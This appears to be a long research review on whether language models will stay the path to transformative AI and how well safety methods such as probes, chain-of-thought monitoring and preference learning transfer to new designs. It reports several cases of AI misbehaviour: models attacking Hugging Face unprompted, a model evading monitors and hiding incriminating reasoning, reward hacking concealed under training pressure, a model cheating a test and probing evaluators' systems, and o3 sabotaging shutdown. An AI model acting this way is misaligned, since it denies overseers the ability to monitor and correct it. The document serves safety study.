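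That older network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended both curves to the computing power typical of notable models and got a factor of about 77 for 2017 and 352 for 2023.

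They estimate that the total gain by 2023 was a factor of 3,360. Because the separate gains multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72%. A better balance between model size and data, worth a factor of 3.7, explains most of the rest. They infer that progress comes in rare jumps with long periods of refinement between them, and that future gains may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

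Genewein and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They attribute the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

Both views have some support. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. They concede that it is sensitive to the exact slopes, and that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs well. They tested no improvements in data. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 they set out to explain, and many small improvements could account for the difference. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, one change of design accounts for most of the gain. Even if small improvements make up the entire shortfall, the transformer's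 share only falls from 72% to 59%.

A large gain doesn't always require a new architecture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models, which use the same kind of network as their predecessors, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If changes of this size keep happening inside the current paradigm, a new paradigm will have to overtake one that is also making large gains.

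The transformer's advantage gives a rough idea of how large a new design's advantage might be. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better methods, grows about tenfold a year. A 77-fold advantage would therefore equal a little under two years of ordinary progress, and a 352-fold advantage about two and a half. That could decide a close race, but it wouldn't be enough if the current paradigm were already close to transformative capability and the new design still needed two years of development.

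An advantage that grows with scale is also hard to notice early. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method could do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. The time needed to develop a new method therefore has to include running a large experiment that someone agreed to pay for on weak evidence.

### When AI systems do the searching

All of this assumes that people do the research and that its pace is fairly steady, which is no longer true. Pachocki thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

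METR has made the most thorough outside attempt to measure AI's current effect on research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and hiring. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

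*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

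Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

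Faster research changes the odds only if it helps either the current paradigm or the unknown approach more than the other. Take the case in which the current paradigm needs ten more years and a newcomer needs one year of development, which gave the newcomer a 50% chance. If AI doubles the speed of everything, someone will find the new approach sooner, but the current paradigm will also arrive in five years. Those five years contain as much searching as ten years did at the old pace, so the newcomer's chance is still 50%.

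At present, AI probably helps the current paradigm more. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and improving an existing training method is often such a task, because researchers can run it and see whether the loss went down. Judging whether a strange new design deserves a large experiment is a different kind of task. If AI doubled the pace of the current paradigm without speeding up the search or a newcomer's development, the newcomer's chance would fall from 50% to 31%. If AI sped up the search fourfold, with development still taking a year, the newcomer's chance would rise to 64%. Nobody has measured how much AI helps with the search, and Lerchner's abstraction barrier, if it exists, would limit that help.

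An AI system that could find and develop the next paradigm without human help would come close to passing Karnofsky's first test for transformative AI, which is to do all the work human scientists would need to do to develop some other world-changing technology. If that system were a language model, the current paradigm would have reached transformative capability first. An unknown approach could get there first with AI's help only if people and language models found it together while the language models still fell short of transformative capability.

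That period may be short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's results as implying, on a naive extrapolation, that AI will fully take over its own improvement in less than a year. If a new design takes a year to develop, that leaves no time to invent one. Few forecasters would rely on such an extrapolation, but it shows why people who expect rapid acceleration would most naturally expect language models to reach transformative capability first.

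### What people have estimated

Few people have published a probability that language models will be the route to transformative AI. One of the more careful estimates comes from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In a June 2025 comment, he gave about 65% to language models having basically scaled to AGI, conditional on AGI arriving before 2035. He was responding to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which defends the old idea that a small team could build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly and with very little computing power. Greenblatt gave a narrow version of that idea about 3%.

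Greenblatt used "AGI" to mean the full automation of AI research, which is closer to transformative capability than most definitions are. He counted reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of the language model route. He said he hadn't thought the number through but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He guessed only 30% for superintelligence. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers what further scaling would bring once AI matches the best humans.

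Greenblatt's 65% covers only futures in which AGI arrives by 2035. This condition raises the number, because if AGI has not arrived by then, language models have probably disappointed. Another commenter would have set the date at 2030 or 2032, when growth in computing power must slow and fresh training text runs short. If language models had not automated AI research by then, the commenter would take that as strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm.

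Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a paradigm shift or burst of better methods would suddenly deliver at least two years of progress, or perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective computing power. That gain is close to the transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage, so he was in effect estimating the chance of a sudden advance about as large as the transformer.

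Thane Ruthenis, commenting in September 2025 on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was far more sceptical than Greenblatt. He gave about 20% to language models scaling to a transformative technology or to catastrophe, and was surer than ever that they would not scale to AGI. His number has no deadline or condition, so it isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's.

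Both estimates are over a year old and predate the mathematics of 2026 and the acceleration in pretraining. Someone who thinks those developments were twice as likely if language models are the route than if they aren't would raise Greenblatt's 65% to 79%. The factor of two is a guess, and it depends partly on a likelihood Salmon thought impossible to estimate.

Greenblatt did not divide up his remaining 35%, which has to cover learned world models, brain-like algorithms, every other known rival, and anything nobody has conceived. History suggests giving the known rivals the larger part, since the broad approaches that succeeded in AI had all been formulated at least ten years before they succeeded. If unconceived approaches get between a quarter and a half of the 35%, their chance is roughly 9% to 17%. Dividing the 21% left after the update in the same way gives them about 5% to 10%.

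## How much safety research would survive a change of design

An approach that nobody has thought of may have only a small chance of reaching transformative capability first, but safety researchers also have to worry that a known rival to language models could do so, and that developers keep changing the design of language models themselves. Researchers developed most current safety methods around transformers that reason in text. A method's *transfer* is how much of its value it keeps when the underlying design changes.

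Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts about how people will keep track of what AI systems do. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) that current methods depend on conditions that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. It calls the properties these methods depend on "contingent", meaning that today's systems happen to have them and later ones may not.

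### Reading a model's internal activity

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Their simplest tool is a probe, for example a linear rule fitted to separate the activations recorded on true statements from those recorded on false ones. To steer a model, they average the difference in activations between examples of a behaviour and examples of its opposite, then add that average to the activations while the model runs.

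Both tools need access to the activations and assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Neither relies on attention, the mechanism that distinguishes transformers, so there was some reason to expect them to work on other networks.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested this on two recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV, which compress their past input into a fixed-size state. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same dataset.

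In their most safety-relevant experiment, they fine-tuned both models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They trained probes to find the right answer using only easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob, where the model's own answer was wrong. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe based on average differences scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, while one based on logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69.

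Scores depended far more on the task than on the design. The first probe scored 0.98 in Mamba and 0.97 in the transformer on one task, but 0.49 and 0.55 on another, which is no better than guessing.

Steering was a little weaker in Mamba, where it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 in the transformer. It barely affected flattery in either. Paulo and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which predicts the next token from each layer's activations. The predictions improved from layer to layer in the recurrent networks, as they do in transformers. The method had already been adapted from one design to another, since its inventors drew on probes that other researchers had used on image classifiers in 2016.

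Text diffusion models, which fill in a masked passage over several rounds, pose a different test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, adapted sparse autoencoders to them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, in the hope that a person can recognise what each feature stands for. In its standard form, training minimises

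‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and *h* lists how active each feature is. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance.

With a diffusion model, unlike an ordinary one, the researchers had to decide whether to collect activations at masked or visible positions, and how to steer a model that revises the same passage thirty times. They scored steering by how strongly the intended concept appeared and how fluent the text remained. In one deep layer, the diffusion model Dream scored 0.24 and Qwen, the matched ordinary model, scored 0.15. In a middle layer, Qwen scored 0.14 and Dream 0.11.

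This was an easier test of transfer than it looks, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained parameters and diffusion models of this kind are built on transformers. Still, LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, gave broadly similar results.

Continual learning could cause more problems for these tools than either of those designs. Researchers fit a probe to one network's activations at one point in time. If the network keeps learning after release, the direction that represented "false" in January may represent something else in June, and someone has to notice and refit the probe. Taylor recommends measuring how far concepts already drift during reinforcement learning, when researchers can still compare the network before and after.

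### Circuits from images to text

A probe can show that a network contains a piece of information, but not how the network computes or uses it. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to answer this harder question, and they have continued to do so through a complete change of architecture.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. They found units that respond to curves at particular angles, and a unit that detects cars by combining a window detector with a wheel detector. The car unit responds more strongly to windows in the upper part of the image and to wheels in the lower part. The weights between the units showed how it combines the detectors.

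Language models had no curve or wheel detectors to study, and transformers route information differently from image networks, so Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic had to develop new mathematics in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They split each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, into a part that determines which earlier tokens the head reads from and a part that determines what it copies. This let them explain a circuit of two heads. The earlier head marks each token with the one before it. The later head uses those marks to find where the current token last appeared and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, this circuit helps the model predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again.

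None of the circuits from the image network was useful for this, but the researchers kept the idea that a network consists of features joined by meaningful weights, and the habit of checking it one small piece at a time. Sparse autoencoders later moved in the opposite direction. They became popular through work on language models, and in 2024 Liv Gorton used them on InceptionV1 to find curve detectors that the original researchers had missed.

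Recent comparisons with Mamba suggest the same. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that circuits in Mamba and a transformer have a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in their functions. So probing can show similar activations in two networks whose parts do different jobs. Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a small transformer keeps different kinds of formatting oddity in separate features, while a small Mamba packs unrelated ones into what they call "junk drawer" neurons. They attribute this to Mamba's fixed-size state. But their Mamba had 130 million parameters and their transformer 70 million, and both are thousands of times smaller than leading models, so the difference could shrink or grow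 with scale.

### Reading written reasoning

Developers use other AI systems to read a reasoning model's written steps, or "chain of thought", and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Chains of thought also helped investigators after several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) reports policy researcher Peter Wildeford's view that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

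*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation of why chain-of-thought monitoring works that depends on the transformer architecture. Inside a transformer, information passes only from each layer to the one above, at the same token or a later one. It can return to the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. A network of 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of successive computation before it has to write a token. For a long enough chain of reasoning, the model has to use the text as working memory.

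That gives the monitor text to read, but the text may not always be intelligible, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think models mostly avoid this because training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. They also distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do so. On an easy task, a model may write down its reasoning from habit, and further training could remove the habit. Only necessity comes close to guaranteeing that the reasoning will be written down, and only for harms that require long reasoning.

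A model no longer needs to write out its reasoning if its design lets long reasoning stay in the activations. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and critics call the hypothetical private language of such systems "neuralese". *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that systems "have to keep looking like LLMs" if developers want to argue from written reasoning that those systems are safe.

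How developers train a model can also weaken the method, even without a new architecture. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its products, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

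### How far reasoning without words has come

In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, partly as a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. If *F* layers run once and a block of *B* layers runs *T* times, the depth is *F* + *T* × *B*. For example, ByteDance's small open model Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times, which gives a depth of 192 without extra parameters.

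Many safety researchers were alarmed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt's comment that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He also said that today's frontier models, including Astra, are still within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, 2026).

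If that is right, Astra is a long way from a system that can reason indefinitely without writing. But its written reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes get past the company's monitors in adversarial tests that instructed it to try. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better or that the monitors missed more, and it is hard to tell which with a monitor that has become weaker.

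It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from looping. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping caused it. He argues that a more capable model needs less written reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct test in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used Ouro because its number of loops is adjustable. On five of their eight tasks, they put the right answer in the prompt as a user's guess and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned relying on it.

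Some of these answers would have been right anyway, so the score has to allow for that. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without the hint and 80% with it. At least half of its successes with the hint then depend on the hint. If the monitor flags 30% of those successes, the score is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 60%. (Scores above 100% count as 100%.)

Here are the scores of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro when the researchers asked it to keep quiet about the hint:

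| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline, and changes in accuracy did not explain the drops that did occur. Looped models showed no general disadvantage compared with ordinary models of similar size or depth. Ouro runs four loops by default, so the eight-loop results come from outside its normal setting. Those results suggest that extra silent computation can make written reasoning less informative, but looped models are not automatically harder to monitor than others.

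Better pretraining may matter at least as much. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as their pretraining loss falls, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with pretraining loss. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has been falling much faster since February, so monitorability could decline quickly.

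In April 2026, *The Depth Ceiling* found that language models struggle to work out complex plans without writing out their reasoning, and called this a crucial safety margin. By October, Wang and colleagues were citing work by Neel Nanda showing that Astra solves complex reasoning problems with no written steps. The tasks were different, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier one, but the safety margin was found only in the models available that spring. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the new models it tested.

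Astra still belongs to the current paradigm by the rule suggested earlier, so a safety method can lose much of its value without any change of paradigm. It matters less to a safety researcher whether a design counts as a new paradigm than whether it has the particular feature that a method needs.

That feature can at least be measured. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a quantity called opaque serial depth, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a practical proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish independently checked figures, including for internal prototypes, because a design is easier to abandon early on.

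Developers might also be able to preserve the feature or work around its loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models directly to write informative reasoning, which helped even when their reasoning had already become less informative, but it leaves open how well the gains survive further training. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists ways to inspect the activations of a model that reasons silently, including probes and networks that translate activations into text. Probes have transferred fairly well between designs, which makes them a sensible backup, although each probe detects only what it was trained to detect.

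### Training behaviour with feedback

Training from human preferences began outside language modeling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score clips, and the agent learned by reinforcement to earn high scores.

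The reward model assumes that if two clips score *a* and *b*, the chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the choices that people made. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, without anyone having written down what a backflip is.

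Two years later, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2. The formula stayed the same, but people now compared pieces of text instead of clips, and the reward model started as a copy of the language model, so it began with what that model had learned about language. The researchers also added a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, because a network trained only to raise its score tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI then used the same method to train ChatGPT.

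Few safety methods have moved to a new design so successfully. This one did because it treats the system simply as something that produces behaviour and adjusts to a reward. It would probably suit some of the proposed successors too. For example, a planner of LeCun's kind needs a goal, and a reward model trained on human choices could help define it.

Feedback from AI depends more on the current paradigm. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues had a language model compare answers according to written principles, which works only if the model can interpret those principles. But a language model could still grade a successor of a different design, as long as it could follow what the successor was doing.

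Both kinds of feedback work only if the judge can assess the system's behaviour, which becomes harder as systems of any design take on longer and more difficult tasks. The effects of feedback also have to last, and if a system kept learning after release, later experience could undo them.

Training on human judgement survived the move to language models, but developers then added another kind of training, and human judgement already has a smaller part than it did in 2022. Korbak and colleagues point out that earlier chatbots were shaped almost entirely by data that people had written or rated, whereas reasoning models learn largely from whether their final answers are right.

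### Testing behaviour from outside

A behavioural test gives a system a task and records what it does. Testers may look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, or set up a tempting situation to see whether the system misbehaves. Of all safety work, this kind depends least on a system's design, because testers need no access to the system's internals. They could test a brain-like system or a synthesised program in much the same way, although they would have to rewrite tests that consist of text.

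A case from UK AISI shows that outside observation can catch a model's misbehavior without anyone reading its reasoning. Staff had accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

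A test that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. It is informative only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This problem seems to come mainly from the models' ability, so an equally capable system with a new design would probably have it too.

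Other assumptions do depend on design. Testers can restore a frozen model to exactly the same state and run it a thousand times, and the model they test is the one that people will use. With continual learning, the system in use would soon differ from the one that passed the tests. Analog hardware could make exact copies impossible, because each chip differs slightly from the next. Taylor lists a related danger in systems that store memories as vectors instead of text, since investigators could no longer read what a system had remembered.

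### Formal models of agents

Before language models dominated the field, some safety researchers worked on mathematical models of ideal agents. Such an agent has an explicit utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

A typical problem was how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. An agent that values finishing its task has a reason to stop them, because it can't finish once it is off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, examined a proposed fix that adds a correction to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the off switch. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the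 press.

The agent also gains nothing by keeping the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues showed that such an agent would have no reason to give a working button to any new agents it built, and they concluded that the problem was still open.

Developers have used almost none of this mathematics to train language models. They cannot add 8 to a language model's utility function, because they never write one. They adjust billions of parameters, and any goals the model has are somewhere in those parameters. Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) extends this criticism to reinforcement learning. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and a system trained this way need not have reward as a goal.

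Defenders reply that the work was meant to be independent of any design, not to supply tools for a particular kind of system. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compares it to asking how fast a cannonball must travel to orbit an airless planet. Nobody will fire that cannonball, but he argues that people who can't answer the question aren't ready to aim a rocket at the Moon. On this view, this research should hold its value better than probes do if the next paradigm is a surprise.

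Later events give the defenders some support. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, occasionally even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This is recognisably the problem from 2015, in a system nobody had in mind then. But the warning could be made without the mathematics. Steve Omohundro had argued informally in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being turned off. Beyond this, the formal work showed that an obvious fix fails, and so far that result has not helped anyone train a model.

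### Tools, concepts and losses

Sorting the cases by what moved gives a fairly consistent picture:

| Safety work | Tools that moved | Concepts that moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering | The procedure for fitting them | Concepts as directions in activations | Each fitted probe |
| Circuit analysis | Sparse autoencoders, with changes | Features joined by meaningful weights | Nearly every particular circuit |
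| Written reasoning | Monitors, for as long as models write | Necessity versus propensity | The assurance that long reasoning appears in text |
| Preference learning | Fitting a reward to comparisons | Reward hacking | Reward models for particular games |
| Formal agent models | Almost none | The shutdown problem | Corrections to a utility function |

General procedures transferred to new designs when they required little of the system, such as a list of activations or a pair of behaviours to compare. Detailed findings about one network mostly didn't transfer. The detailed work was still useful, because researchers developed the general procedures by doing it. Elhage and colleagues might not have looked for circuits in transformers if nobody had spent years on curve detectors. These examples are also the ones people remember. Many safety papers about game-playing agents led to no later work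 on language models, and nobody has counted them.

A bigger limitation is that every tool in the table moved from one neural network to another. Image classifiers, Atari agents, Mamba and Astra all consist of layers of adjustable numbers trained by following gradients. A probe needs activations, and preference learning needs something that a reward can gradually adjust. If Chollet's approach produced a system that stored its knowledge as short programs, those programs would have no activations for a probe to measure. People might not need a probe, since they can read a short program directly, but a program of a million lines could be as opaque as a network.

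The concept of reward hacking also applies to at least one older program that was not a neural network. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a symbolic program that invented rules of thumb and rated them by how much they contributed to discoveries. One rule quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators. Eurisko had no gradients or activations, but researchers who work on reward hacking today would recognise the problem.

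## Dividing safety research between known and unknown systems

Safety researchers can study today's language models directly, but some of what they learn will lose its value if another kind of system reaches transformative capability first. They were arguing about how to handle this risk before language models became the leading approach to AI.

### The case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, should focus on what he called "prosaic" AGI. He meant a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Its developers would add computing power, data and a lot of tinkering to existing methods.

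His first premise was that this could happen. He put the chance above 10%, because over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required people to understand how thinking works. He guessed that someone forced in 1990 to describe a concrete route to AGI could easily have given learning algorithms a 10% to 20% chance.

Christiano then argued that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. He expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning, which works best with a reward that is easy to calculate. His example was an organisation run by software that was trained to maximise the organisation's profit. While the software was weak, shareholders and the law could keep it under control. A much stronger version might outcompete human firms at making widgets and at manipulating people and governments, and nobody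 knew how to train it to serve the shareholders' wider interests.

Waiting for prosaic AGI to exist wouldn't help much, because by definition it comes without a deep discovery about intelligence. Christiano thought that being able to experiment on it might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't show them what to do if they had no idea how to proceed.

He also argued that work could start at once, because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as a network's architecture. Even if those details mattered enormously, he calculated, there was a limit to how much not knowing them could slow progress. Suppose that each possible design needs completely different safety work, and that the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being the right one. Someone who works only on that design has a one-in-four chance of doing useful work. Knowing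 the right design in advance would make the work certain to be useful, so it would speed up progress by at most a factor of four. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely design.

That is a limit on the average loss, which may be the wrong thing to measure. A researcher who bets on the most likely design does useful work one time in four, and the other three times the world gets a system that nobody prepared for.

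Christiano's last premise was that work on aligning prosaic AGI is worth doing even if prosaic AGI is far from certain, because whatever people eventually build will probably share some of its techniques. He also thought that prosaic AGI was more likely if AI arrived within 15 years, and that an hour of alignment work might then be worth ten times as much as if AI came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem.

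Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible approach. He added that if they were right, it was important to find out early, because developers would have to agree among themselves not to build such systems.

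Ten years later, his 10% looks much too low as a forecast. The transformer appeared seven months after his essay, and few people would call it a new idea about how intelligence works. He was right that researchers could start safety work early. In 2017 he and his colleagues used human preferences to train simulated robots, and others later used the same method to train ChatGPT.

He was less right about the details. He expected most capabilities to come from reinforcement learning, but developers first got broad ability by training models to predict text. As a result, their models reason in words, and safety teams now rely heavily on reading that reasoning. Nobody could have developed this method in 2016 or foreseen that a change of architecture might weaken it.

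### Three other bets

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them readily agree that AI methods might change in important ways, but then answer every other question as if they won't. He works on the safety of brain-like AI partly because hardly anyone else would do it.

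Byrnes thinks the cortex does the brain's learning, while older parts such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward through innate drives like hunger and the wish for company. Engineers who copied the cortex's learning algorithm would have to write the drives themselves, so he asks which reward function would produce a system that cares about people. He looks for clues in how human social instincts work.

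This would also be useful for at least one rival that people are already pursuing, Silver and Sutton's plan for learning from experience, because any system that learns mainly from reward needs a good reward. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists an essay in which Byrnes argues that the plan has an unsolved alignment problem.

The strongest objection is that Byrnes has picked one alternative out of many. Even if Greenblatt assumes that something very different from language models reaches transformative capability first, he doesn't put most of his probability on brain-like AI. The work could also do harm, because learning how the brain learns is part of learning how to build a copy. Studying the brain's drives is less risky in this respect than studying the cortex.

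Researchers in agent foundations, the tradition behind the shutdown problem, hope to avoid picking a design. They reason that any system that pursues goals effectively has to form beliefs, compare outcomes, and deal with people who may want to change it or switch it off. A theorem about how such a system must behave would apply to a transformer, a copy of the cortex, or a design nobody has thought of.

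MIRI, where researchers did much of this work, also introduced a second programme, in the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, for the case in which AGI shares many qualities with the machine learning systems of the day. The programme's research agenda, by Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016), required solutions to work on systems far more capable than any that existed. It considered a solution unsatisfactory if it relied on the system's failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Reading a model's written reasoning does not meet a standard like this, because it relies on the model's inability to do long reasoning silently. A safety method therefore has to transfer to more capable systems even if their design never changes.

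A theorem in agent foundations covers only systems that satisfy its assumptions, and nobody can yet tell whether a particular neural network does, so the results might apply only to ideal agents that nobody builds. In 2024 MIRI itself gave up most of its technical research for advocacy because it no longer expected such research to succeed in time.

Genewein and colleagues also call for theory that doesn't depend on the paradigm, starting from a mathematical ideal called Universal AI. The ideal agent considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more, and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the report, helped develop this theory. It describes the limit of machine intelligence but not how to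 build such a machine, so researchers can use it to reason about superintelligence before they know its design.

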